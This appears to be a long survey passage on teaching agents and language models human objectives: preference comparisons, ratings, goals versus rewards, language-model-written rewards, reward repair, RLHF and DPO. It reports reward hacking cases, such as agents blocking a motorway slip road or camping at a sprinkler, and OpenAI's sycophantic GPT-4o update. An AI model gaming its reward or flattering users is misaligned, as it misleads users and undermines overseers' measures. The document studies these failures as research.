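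This method still relies on comparisons, but the builders usually make them in advance, and they judge which clip is softer instead of which is better. The program fits softness scores to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, just as the standard method fits rewards. It then learns a reward function that takes a list of targets as an extra input. If the targets are −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size, the robot gets the most reward by walking in a way that scores close to both.

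The user's answers therefore move the targets, which the robot's policy follows, and don't enter a loss. This can be very efficient. Suppose softness runs from −2 to 2 and the program always tries the middle of the remaining range. Five answers of "softer" or "less soft" then narrow the range from 4 points to 4/32 = 0.125. In the standard method, five answers would barely constrain the reward model.

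On four tasks covering nine qualities, about ten rounds of feedback were enough to get the desired behaviour, whereas the 2017 method needed hundreds of comparisons. But this count leaves out the roughly 200 clips that the builders labelled beforehand. A manufacturer can do that work once for all its customers. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants a quality the builders didn't think of may have to label the clips themselves.

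The number of rounds also doesn't measure how hard each round is for the user, who has to work out which quality is wrong and may only know that the robot's walk looks odd. Saracay and colleagues' boot buyer had never heard of lug depth, so would not have asked for more of it. Guan and colleagues agree that comparisons suit knowledge people can't put into words, and recommend their own method when people can name some of what they want but couldn't write the whole reward function.

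### Comparing groups of clips on a map

With the tool in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, users still judge which behaviour is better, but they compare many clips at once. The program groups the agent's recent behaviours by similarity, combines those groups into larger ones, and draws the result as concentric rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is a single behaviour, and segments farther out are increasingly large groups. Clicking a segment shows its clips. Coloured lines across the middle show which behaviours the user has already compared, and grey lines mark suggested comparisons, where the reward models' predictions differ.

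The program turns each choice between groups into pairs of clips for the Bradley-Terry loss. If the user prefers a group of eight clips to a group of five, there are 40 possible pairs, but agents trained on all the possible pairs often got stuck on mediocre behaviour. The program therefore draws only eight pairs, the size of the larger group, so that every clip appears at least once.

The ten participants spent 21 minutes with each tool and produced 86.7% more preferences with the map than with plain pairs. This figure counts the pairs that the program drew from each judgement, so a single choice between two groups of eight adds eight preferences. The true reward contradicted 10.8% of the preferences from the map and 12.8% of those from plain pairs. The agents earned an average reward of 1,043 with the map and 648 without it, a 60.9% increase, and the map produced the better agent in seven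 of the ten sessions. The paper doesn't claim statistical significance for the difference in reward because the sample was small.

Its simulations suggest that the benefit may come more from choosing what to compare than from comparing in groups. When every method had to produce the same number of preferences, groups chosen by the program led to significantly worse agents than plain pairs did. Groups chosen by a simulated user led to better agents than plain pairs, though not significantly (p = 0.078). But the simulated user knew the true reward of every behaviour and used it to pick comparisons covering the whole range from bad to good, whereas a real user has to find that range by watching clips.

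Teaching this way takes skill. Participants had half an hour of training on the tools, and the paper says that users should be "concentrated and well-trained". One participant preferred plain pairs because there were only three options. Another, whose agent scored highest with the map, still found the map more mentally demanding. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) credits the map with reducing cognitive load by showing people their earlier comparisons, but participants in the original study, which Shi worked on, reported the opposite.

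*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) also had people compare groups of robot behaviours, and found this 17.8% more effective than comparing pairs. Comparing groups is promising, since two projects have now found some advantage to it with real people, but the map is a tool for specialists.

### Rating one clip at a time

Someone comparing two clips can tell the program which is better, but not that both are terrible. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore asks users to rate one clip at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good.

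Their program adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and rescales the sums to run from 0 to 1. It divides this range into bands, one for each rating. A clip with a rescaled sum of R falls into the band between B_i and B_{i+1} with a probability proportional to

exp(−k (R − B_i)(R − B_{i+1}))

where a larger k means a more consistent rater. Suppose there are three ratings, the bands meet at one third and two thirds, and k is 10. A clip with R = 0.5 then has a 60% chance of being rated neutral and a 20% chance each of bad and good. If the person says "neutral", the cross-entropy loss is 0.51, and if they say "good", it is 1.62. The program sets the edges so that each band holds as many clips as the person gave that rating. A harsh judge therefore gets a wide band for "bad".

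Kharyal and colleagues object that this loss pulls all the clips with the same rating towards the middle of their band, even though one good clip may be much better than another. Their method, R4 ("Ranked Return Regression for RL"), uses only the order of the ratings. It draws one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by their predicted rewards, and averages the squared differences between rank and rating. If clips rated 1, 2 and 0 have predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no mistakes, the user's true reward function is always among the best fits under R4, but not always under the earlier method.

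Each rating implies comparisons with many other clips. If a person rates 100 clips and uses each of five ratings 20 times, there are 4,000 pairs in which one clip has the higher rating. The ratings carry much less information than 4,000 separate comparisons could, because a choice among five ratings carries at most 2.32 bits, or 232 bits for all 100 clips. That is still more than twice the 100 bits that 100 plain comparisons can carry.

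White and colleagues report that, in tests with real people, ratings can lead to better agents than comparisons, and that people found rating less demanding, discouraging and frustrating. Koppol and colleagues similarly found that a thumbs up or down took less mental effort than a comparison on the spacecraft task. The best number of rating levels differed by task in White and colleagues' simulations. Five or six levels beat comparisons on a walking task, but with a four-legged robot, two or three beat comparisons and adding more made the results worse.

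R4's human study can't settle whether ratings beat comparisons, because its eight participants only gave ratings. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents trained with R4 on people's ratings scored an average of 1,410, compared with 724 for White and colleagues' method. Participants rated their workload low, at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but we don't know whether comparisons would have been more work. Seven of the eight had a background in computing or AI, and all eight received guidance on what to look for, such as that several hops in a row are better than one.

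Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with PEBBLE and two of its successors, using simulated teachers. R4 reached a significantly higher final reward on four of six tasks. Every method got the same number of answers, but the test was unequal in two other respects. The comparison methods needed twice as many clips, while each rating could carry more information than a comparison.

Ratings are also vulnerable to the rising standards that Knox and Stone suspected in TAMER's trainers. A user may rate the same clip 4 early in the session and 3 later, and the program will infer a difference that doesn't exist. R4's participants could extend the scale, for instance by giving a −1 when they saw something worse than what they had rated 0. That helps when users need a rating beyond the ends of the scale, but not when the meaning of a 3 gradually changes.

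### Which gains hold for non-experts?

The table compares the main test of each kind of answer.

| Kind of answer | Who took part | What the test measured | Result | Was the baseline given equal time or equal questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming features, Peng and colleagues | 36 online workers, 12 per group | Accuracy of the learned reward function | Better than plain comparisons, mainly when few features mattered | Equal questions (30) |
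| Comparative language, Yang and colleagues | 10 people, most with machine-learning experience | Survey scores and ratings of the chosen movements | Survey scores 23.9% higher; movements also rated higher | Equal questions (20), with 11.3% less time per question for language |
| More or less of a quality, Guan and colleagues | The result counts answers, not people | Answers needed to get the desired behaviour | About 10, against hundreds of comparisons | Neither; the builders' 200 labelled clips are extra |
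| Groups on a map, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison* | 10 users of reinforcement learning | Preferences collected and the agent's reward | 86.7% more preferences; reward 60.9% higher, without a claim of significance | Equal time (21 minutes) |
| Single ratings (R4), Kharyal and colleagues | 8 people, 7 of them from computing or AI | The agent's reward, and workload | Better than an earlier rating method; workload 2.05 out of 7 | No comparisons in the human study; equal questions in simulation |

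Comparing methods on the same number of questions favors richer answers, because each one should teach more than a single choice of left or right. Users care more about how long the teaching takes. If a comparison takes 4 seconds and a written reason adds 16, then 30 comparisons with reasons take as long as 150 without, so the reasons have to teach at least as much as the other 120 comparisons would. In the language study, the richer answers were better even for the time they took, since they were both quicker to give and more useful. The same is probably true in the mushroom study, but with 12 people per group it could easily have missed a real difference in time.

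The mushroom study also offers the best evidence of a gain for non-experts. Its participants came from the general public in Britain and the United States, and were screened for reliable work and fluent English, not for technical knowledge. But the study shows only that such people can point out the important features of a rule they have been given. They did not have to work out their own preferences, and the study did not require an agent to practise anything.

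Comparative language comes closer to ordinary teaching, because participants could set the robot's speed to their own taste. Typing "move slower" takes no knowledge of machine learning, so people with less experience may well benefit too. The case for the map is weaker, since even specialists found it demanding. Adjusting qualities looks easy for anyone who can name what is wrong, but we can't infer much about how many people can do that from the reduction in answers needed.

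Richer forms of feedback also need preparation, and an engineer has to do most of it before the user arrives, guessing what the user will care about. Naming features requires a program that can recognise each feature, comparative language requires recorded movements with matching sentences, and adjusting qualities requires labelled clips. Plain comparisons and ratings need none of this, which is a large part of their appeal for a task that nobody has taught before.

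A system can also let users give reasons without requiring them. Peng and colleagues' loss adds a term for the choice to a term for the features, and the program can leave out the second when a user has nothing to add. Users could explain that the robot came too close to the stove in one clip, or just pick the clip that looks better if they can't say why.

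## Could non-experts state their objective directly instead?

Researchers ask people to compare clips partly because they assume that non-experts can't write an objective themselves. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested that assumption in *Goals vs. Rewards*. They knew of no earlier study comparing how well non-experts use different ways of stating an objective.

### Goals against rewards

The study compared two ways for users to state an objective: goals and reward functions. A *goal* is a list of facts that should be true at the end, and the robot looks for the shortest way to make them all true. A *reward function*, in this study, is a table with a row for each fact and a column for each action. If the user puts 50 in the cell where "the robot is holding the suitcase" meets "exit the task", the robot gets 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. Points count for less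 the later they are earned, so the robot scores higher by finishing sooner.

Participants watched a video of a robot and wrote an objective that would produce the same behaviour. Rani and colleagues call an objective correct if the behaviour in the video is one of the best ways to satisfy it. An objective is *underspecified* if some other behaviour would satisfy it equally well. In the extreme case, a table full of zeros is correct because every behaviour earns the same reward, but the robot could do anything. An objective is *overspecified* if it singles out the right behaviour but a shorter objective would too. Length is measured by the number of facts in a goal or non-zero cells in a table. Overspecifying may keep the robot from finding a clever solution, but underspecifying is riskier because it leaves room for behaviour nobody wanted.

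Fifteen people, ten of whom had never taken a course in AI, each stated the objective for three tasks both as a reward table and as a goal. The tasks were moving a suitcase, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a car that needed charging. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions. The participants got 21 of 45 reward tables right, but only 8 of 45 goals.

Most of the incorrect goals were wrong because people included intermediate steps. For example, they wrote that the robot was holding the suitcase, although it had put the suitcase down by the end of the video, so the goal described an end state the robot couldn't reach. A reward table can include such a step by giving it points. The scoring also slightly favoured rewards, because four of the 21 tables counted as correct were underspecified, whereas incomplete goals counted as wrong.

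Rani and colleagues then ran two variants with new participants. Another group did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos a given objective would lead to.

| Task | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an objective | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Write one after a video that marks facts as they stop being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Write one for the suitcase task, scoring facts without actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |
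| Predict behaviour from an objective | 15 | 93% | 91% |

Once the videos made the facts clearer, people did about equally well with goals and rewards. The samples are tiny (the 73% and 67% are 11 and 10 of 15 answers), but they don't support the idea that rewards are too hard for ordinary people.

People still strongly preferred goals. In the main study, 87% found goals easier to specify. They rated the mental demand of writing a reward at 12.7 out of 20, against 9.4 for a goal, and a reward took them 149 seconds to write, against 82 for a goal. They also rated their own performance higher with goals (14.2 against 10.2) even though they got far fewer goals than rewards right, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the robot would do what they wanted.

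The small size of the tasks limits these results more than the number of participants does. The researchers had reduced each scene to a handful of true-or-false facts, so people could go through all of them. A household robot has many continuous sensor readings, and its owner has no list of the ones that matter. Nothing in the tasks happened by chance and the robots couldn't get stuck in loops, which ruled out some of the worst mistakes in a reward function. The participants could also see the right behaviour, while someone writing a reward at home has to imagine what else the robot might do to earn it.

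### Experts get rewards wrong too

Even experts in reinforcement learning write rewards with oversights and inaccuracies, according to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, a 2023 study by Booth and colleagues that Rani and colleagues cite. Experts usually adjust a reward by trial and error, which can produce one that works only in the set-up where they tried it or doesn't describe the task properly.

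Researchers study reward hacking with test problems that show what such faults look like. In one, automated cars near a motorway entrance are rewarded for the average speed of all the vehicles, and they learn to block the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway flows freely. In another, the reward for setting pandemic restrictions counts health and the economy but leaves out the political damage from lockdowns, and the agent keeps restrictions high when infections are low. In a third, the reward for giving insulin emphasises the cost of treatment, and the agent saves money but harms the patient's health.

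Researchers chose these cases because they go wrong, so the cases don't show how often experts fail. But at least the first two rewards sound sensible, and a course in machine learning only partly helps people spot such loopholes in advance.

### Letting a language model judge

A user can also have a language model assign the reward. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's wishes and a written account of what the agent had just done, then asked whether the behaviour fitted the wishes. "Yes" became a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. The user could state the wishes as a phrase or a few labelled examples.

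Explanations made a large difference. In one test, the agent had to accept or reject offers to split a sum of money, as a user with a particular sense of fairness would. Given ten labelled offers, GPT-3 was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier trained on the same ten. Given only one offer with a short explanation, GPT-3 remained accurate but the classifier didn't. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32% on average.

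Kwon and colleagues then ran a pilot study with ten users, who each chose a negotiating style for an agent, such as polite, stubborn or versatile. The users picked three sample negotiations, said whether each showed that style, and explained why. They then rated how well agents trained on these examples matched their style in new negotiations, giving them 3.72 out of 5. Agents trained on the same examples with the answers reversed got 1.56.

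So a few explained examples were enough to bring an agent's behaviour closer to what users wanted. But the pilot compared it with an agent trained to do the opposite, which is easy to beat, and didn't include agents taught by comparisons. The method also needs a program that describes the agent's behaviour in words, which is simple for a negotiation and much harder for a robot's walk.

### Letting a language model write the reward

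The language model can write a reward function as code, as Eureka does, instead of judging every attempt. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that this works only if the code runs and matches what the user meant. A program can check the first condition, but the second is harder to check.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested how closely rewards written by Gemini 3 match a known objective. Gemini 3 worked from very detailed descriptions by another language model that had seen the true reward's code. Few real users could be so precise. The researchers then ranked 500 runs by the new reward and by the true one, and measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

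For traffic control, agreement was perfect when the aim was just a high average speed, but it fell to 0.17 when the aim was to balance speed against safe distances. For an insulin reward that put the patient's health first, agreement was 0.21.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also had Gemini 3 compare hypothetical outcomes using the same descriptions, then fitted a reward to its choices. In the pandemic task, for instance, Gemini might have to choose between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. With comparisons, agreement rose from 0.21 to 0.84 on the insulin task but reached only 0.20 on the harder traffic task.

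The insulin result suggests that a language model, like a person, may be better at comparing outcomes than at putting numbers on a trade-off. But the researchers also used a long exchange between two language models to choose what the reward should measure, which may explain part of the improvement. No people took part, so it is unknown whether users could judge imagined outcomes, some of which are physically impossible.

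*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence involving non-experts. It starts from instructions that an ordinary reward can't express. For example, the owner of the table-clearing robot might want all the glasses put away before any plates, but a reward that depends only on the present scene and action may not reflect what the robot carried last. Qian and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write two pieces of code. One scores the choice of the next subtask, taking the previous one into account, and the other scores how the robot carries it out.

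Thirty non-experts watched videos and rated how well agents followed instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. In a rescue task, agents trained with the two-part reward averaged 4.64 overall, against 3.46 for agents trained with an ordinary reward from the same language model. For chopping vegetables in a set order, the scores were 4.47 and 1.70. The differences are large, but the participants only judged how agents followed instructions that the researchers had written. In the rescue task, about half the agents with two-part rewards got full marks from everyone, so a user might have to look at several before finding one that follows the instructions well.

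In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people, including five robot novices, typed corrections to a robot's movements in their own words, and the robot learned the intended reward by the end of the session. But the researchers had chosen the preference in advance and showed participants the ideal movement beside the robot's own. Neither study tested whether non-experts could describe what they themselves wanted.

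### Writing code and choosing videos

A user who can't describe what they want may still be able to pick the best result. *ICPL* ("In-Context Preference Learning"; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) combines such choices with reward functions written by a language model. The model reads a description of the task and parts of the simulator's code, then writes six reward functions. A program trains an agent on each one, and the user watches six videos and picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the reward code behind both choices and records of the training, and writes six new reward functions.

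Yu and colleagues report that this cuts the number of human answers by a factor of at least 30. In each round, picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the rest takes four. Five rounds take 45, and choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49. On seven of nine simulated tasks, the method scored higher with 49 answers than PEBBLE did with 15,000, a ratio of more than 300, which is well above the claimed 30. On the other two, every method reached the top score with 49 answers.

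Most of the saving comes from the language model, though, and not from better use of the answers. Yu and colleagues also had it write 30 reward functions without any feedback and kept the best. The scores on four of the harder tasks were:

| Task | PEBBLE, 49 answers | PEBBLE, 15,000 answers | Language model without feedback | ICPL, 49 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
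| Two-legged robot | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Robot hand (Shadow) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
| Robot hand (Allegro) | 0.15 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

Before anyone had given it feedback, the language model beat PEBBLE, which used 15,000 answers, on all seven tasks. It would still need some human input, because finding the best of 30 videos takes a person 29 comparisons. In all these tests, a program that knew the true score gave the answers. Each figure is the best of five complete attempts, so a user who tries once should expect a worse result, whichever method they use.

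Yu and colleagues tested the method with seven volunteers who had no experience of the tasks. On five of the simulated tasks, the volunteers' choices led to scores somewhat higher than those without feedback, and mostly lower than those with simulated answers. But the trials with volunteers used GPT-4o, while those with simulated answers used GPT-4, so the newer model may explain some of the gain over no feedback.

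The most convincing result is for a task with no known reward, making a simulated human figure jump like a real person. Without guidance, the language model's rewards tended to produce a figure that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which counts as a jump if the only test is leaving the ground. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a figure that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never got off the floor. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the figure was bending both legs and leaning forward to jump. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred this to the best result obtained without feedback. They compared only one pair of videos, so the vote is weak evidence about other tasks, but it is hard to see how the volunteer could have written that first choice as a rule.

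The user needs to give only a small number of answers but has to wait between rounds, because each round trains new agents from scratch. The volunteers waited several hours before they could answer again.

### Repairing a rough reward

If people can write a reward that is mostly right, comparisons need only correct the parts that an agent exploits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this with a method called preference-based reward repair. The user supplies a rough reward, and the program learns a correction g:

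repaired reward = rough reward + g

The correction is a neural network that assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and it starts at zero.

One test task is a small grid where a robot should water nine tomato plants. The rough reward counts the plants that look watered, but one cell has a sprinkler that makes all nine look watered while the robot stands there. A round of repair begins by training an agent on the rough reward, and this agent goes to the sprinkler and stays there.

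The program then takes 19 of the agent's runs and 19 runs by a *reference policy*, an existing way of behaving that needn't be good. Here, the reference policy waters only three plants. The teacher compares each of the agent's runs with each reference run, which gives 19 × 19 = 361 comparisons, and generally prefers the three watered plants to the sprinkler.

The rough reward got these comparisons wrong, and the program could fix it either by lowering the score for the sprinkler or by raising the score for the three plants. Suppose the scores are as follows:

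| Behaviour | True value | Rough reward | After lowering the loser | After raising the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the sprinkler | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Water three plants | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Water all nine plants | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Both repairs agree with the teacher. After the sprinkler's score drops, the agent's best option is to water all nine plants, which nobody has yet shown it. If the three plants' score rises instead, the agent copies the mediocre reference policy. The program therefore adds two penalties to the usual loss:

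loss = preference loss + λ₁ · (average of g(A)² + g(B)² where the rough reward chose correctly) + λ₂ · (average of g(winner)² where it chose wrongly)

Here g(A) is the total correction over run A. The λ₁ penalty discourages changes where the rough reward already matches the teacher's preferences. The λ₂ penalty discourages changes to the winner's score, so most of the correction falls on the loser. Both penalties weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so later answers can outweigh them. The program then trains a new agent on the repaired reward and starts another round.

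The reference policy matters because an agent's own runs may not reveal what it is missing. The method in *Residual Reward Models* also corrects a rough reward, but it compares the agent's runs with each other. In the tomato task, every run went to the sprinkler, and the better ones passed three plants on the way. The program learned to value those three plants but not the rest.

### How many answers does repair save?

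The paper gives no single figure for the saving. After two rounds, repair clearly outperformed every other method on the tomato, insulin and pandemic tasks, and matched the standard method on the traffic task. In the tomato task, the standard method still failed after 1,800 answers. It had learned that runs with more visits to plants were better, so it rewarded every visit, and the agent stayed beside a single plant.

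Two rounds take 722 answers for each of the tomato and traffic tasks, 3,042 for the insulin task and 12,482 for the pandemic task. A program gave all of these answers. At the 2017 contractors' pace, a person would need 36 to 60 minutes to give 722 answers and 10 to 17 hours to give 12,482. The real time would probably be longer, because most of the pairs were whole runs instead of short clips. Ranking the runs may be faster. The 361 pairs in a round of the tomato task come from only 38 runs, so a user who ranked those runs would have answered every comparison.

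The user doesn't need a good reference policy, because a random one worked nearly as well. A rough reward that undervalues good behaviour is more of a problem. When the researchers made the rough reward punish visits to three of the nine plants, repair still led to nearly optimal behaviour, but it took more answers. They also constructed a case in which the agent never tries the best option, because the rough reward scores it too low and no comparison includes it. On the insulin task, a new agent's performance eventually got worse when it was trained for much longer than during the repair, so a repaired reward may still contain faults that an agent can learn to exploit with more training.

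### What the user has to know, and what they can notice

Each of these methods requires something different from the user, and none of them helps someone who hasn't formed a preference yet.

| Method | What the user has to know | An error they can notice | An error they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a goal | Which facts should be true at the end | A goal the robot can't reach | A missing fact, until the robot does something unwanted |
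| Writing a reward | Everything that matters, and how much | An agent openly collecting points without doing the task | A bad trade-off in a situation that rarely comes up |
| Describing the aim to a language model | Words or examples for what they want | Behaviour that plainly breaks an instruction | The weight the language model gave to each aim |
| Choosing between videos of trained agents (ICPL) | What good behaviour looks like | Clumsy or unnatural movement | Anything a video doesn't show |
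| Repairing a rough reward | Roughly what matters, and which of two runs is better | An exploit, when it appears next to ordinary behaviour | Good behaviour that the rough reward scores too low for the agent to try |

Apart from goals that the robot can't reach, users mostly find errors by watching what the agent does, even when they began by writing something down. Yu and colleagues left one task, in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, out of their trials with people because nobody could tell from the videos whether it was obeying.

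Repair seems the most promising of these methods for someone who knows a subject well but has no training in machine learning. A doctor could write a rough reward for an insulin pump without anticipating every loophole, then compare the agent's blood-sugar records with those from ordinary treatment. Most other people could write a similar reward, but they couldn't read the records well enough to correct it.

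## Do language-model assistants learn their users' objectives this way?

OpenAI said when it released ChatGPT that it had trained the model with RLHF, and developers have since used the method on many leading language models. The mathematics needed only small changes, and the bigger difference is in who gives the feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is using a system that other people, mostly paid, have already taught, unlike a waiter who teaches his own robot what he wants by comparing clips of it.

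### A reply in place of a clip

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which could continue almost any text but often didn't do what its user asked. GPT-3 first learned to imitate good replies to about 13,000 prompts, many of them written by contractors. Contractors then ranked several replies to each of some 33,000 other prompts from best to worst, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the language model replied to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the replies, and PPO adjusted the language model to score higher.

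Here the prompt x is the situation and the whole reply y is a single action with a single score, r(x, y). This removes some of the problems with clips. Two replies to one prompt start from the same situation, and the rater reads both to the end, so it hardly matters whether people judge by partial return or by regret, at least if the conversation stops there. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount, say 2 points, to the score of every reply to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, whereas a similar shift could keep a robot from ever reaching its door.

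The main addition is a penalty for moving away from the model that the last step began with. Training tries to make this as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the new model answers prompt x with reply y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the old model. Both averages are taken over the prompts and the new model's replies. The second average, known as the KL divergence, is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the new model gives more probability to replies that the old one would rarely write. β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, and is unrelated to the β that measured a simulated teacher's reliability.

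Developers need the penalty because the reward model was trained mostly on replies like the old model's, and its scores for very different text may be meaningless. The penalty also discourages the new model from giving the same high-scoring reply over and over. Under this objective, the best new model gives each reply a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Suppose the old model gives a curt reply 80% of the time and a friendly one 20% of the time, and the friendly one scores 1 point more. With β = 1, the best new model is friendly 40% of the time. With β = 0.2, it is friendly 97% of the time, and without the penalty, 100%.

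Direct preference optimisation (DPO) runs this calculation backwards. If the new model is the best one for some reward function, the change in each reply's probability shows how that function scores it. In the example with β = 1, the friendly reply went from 0.20 to 0.405 and the curt one from 0.80 to 0.595, and log(0.405/0.20) − log(0.595/0.80) = 1, which is the gap in reward. The program therefore doesn't need a separate network to hold the scores. It takes β times this difference of logarithms as the gap, puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjusts the language model itself until the formula predicts the raters' choices well. The scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1 would take a great deal of computation, but it is the same for both replies and cancels out.

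In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO on summaries, short dialogues and control of tone. DPO is also much easier to run, and Meta used it in training Llama 3. But ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, often between replies that an earlier model wrote. This carries the same risk as in the 2017 Pong test, when all the questions were asked at the start. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert mentions stale replies as one suspected reason why reinforcement learning can still get better results. Some newer versions of DPO therefore collect fresh comparisons during training.

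### The people who compare

OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT, selected by a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model, but the contractors decided what counted as a good answer. They also did most of the judging when OpenAI tested the trained model on prompts from customers whose data wasn't used in training.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to a model that had only imitated the written examples 73% of the time. The second result is better evidence for the value of comparisons. Contractors who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of a few individuals. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their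 contractors and researchers, and that broader groups of users still need to be studied.

Developers now buy comparisons of replies from specialised companies, according to Lambert, under contracts with long written instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. A small contract costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks, with much of the early data going to waste. He lists as open questions whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether judging replies all day changes what they prefer. The same doubts applied to the 2017 contractors, but the instruction "prefer the robot that moves further to the right" leaves less room for personal taste than "prefer the more helpful reply".

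Raters who share a set of guidelines still often disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which used comparisons to improve a language model's summaries, raters agreed with each other on 72% of pairs in the training data, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers agreed among themselves on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing the pairs. Taking the majority answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

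The 72% agreement could come from mistakes or from real differences in what raters want. If all raters want the same kind of summary but each picks the wrong one 17% of the time, two raters agree on 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of pairs. Agreement is also 72% if nobody makes mistakes but 17% of raters want the opposite of what the rest want. The researchers' agreement reached 95% after discussion, which suggests that many of their disagreements were oversights, although people who talk things over sometimes just give way. They were also colleagues on the same project, so their tastes may have been unusually close. A majority vote corrects oversights, but when people want different things, it just removes the minority's answers.

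### One reward model for people who disagree

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about a faulty computer, one technical and one in plain words. Seventy-five of them know the jargon and find the technical answer slightly better. The other 25 can't follow it.

| | Technical answer's lead in points | Chance of choosing the technical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 75 raters who know the jargon | +1 | 73.1% |
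| 25 raters who don't | −5 | 0.7% |
| Reward model fitted to all the answers | +0.2 | 55.0% |
| True average over the 100 raters | −0.5 | |

The reward model ranks the technical answer higher, although it is half a point worse on average. A rater who can't understand an answer casts the same vote against it as a rater who mildly dislikes it, so the 75 people who slightly prefer the technical answer outvote the 25 who can't understand it.

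Training then exaggerates the raters' 55 to 45 preference for the technical answer. If the old model gave the technical and plain answers equally often and β is 0.05, the best new model gives the technical answer 98% of the time.

The reward model scores a reply to a particular prompt, so it can learn that plain words are better after "I don't know much about computers" and technical ones after an error log. It cannot adjust its scores to a user's needs if the prompt gives no hint of them.

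### What happened when users gave the ratings

Hired raters have to guess what the person who wrote a prompt wanted. Companies already collect some judgements from users, who know what they wanted. ChatGPT has shown people two replies and asked which they prefer, and Lambert reports that companies such as Midjourney fine-tune their image generators on which of several pictures users select. Companies usually pool these answers, which changes whose preferences are counted but doesn't give any user a personal reward function.

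In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence in training an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies, and that the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The new model reached all users on 25 April. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release.

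Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial with users had little chance of exposing the problem, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause it.

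It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't report the effect of the ratings alone. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the shift worse.

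Still, the explanation is plausible, because people press the button right after reading a reply. Praise for a bad business plan feels good at that moment, and the loss comes later. OpenAI said in its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant had the same problem until its simulated customers saw a likely outcome before rating. The experiment and the GPT-4o case are good evidence against relying on instant ratings, but weaker evidence against letting users judge, since a user who came back a month later might have given the business advice a thumbs-down.

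Hired raters have similar weaknesses. Lambert says the common biases in comparison data include sycophancy and a preference for long replies and certain kinds of formatting. He also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the replies, a question he credits to the researcher John Schulman. That person knows best what the prompt meant, but is also the one a reply can flatter.

### A reward model for each user

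A developer could instead keep each user's answers separate and give the reward model a third input, u, for the user, so that it learns r(x, y, u). In the computer example, it could learn a lead of +1 for one person and −5 for another, so the majority's preference would not override anyone else's.

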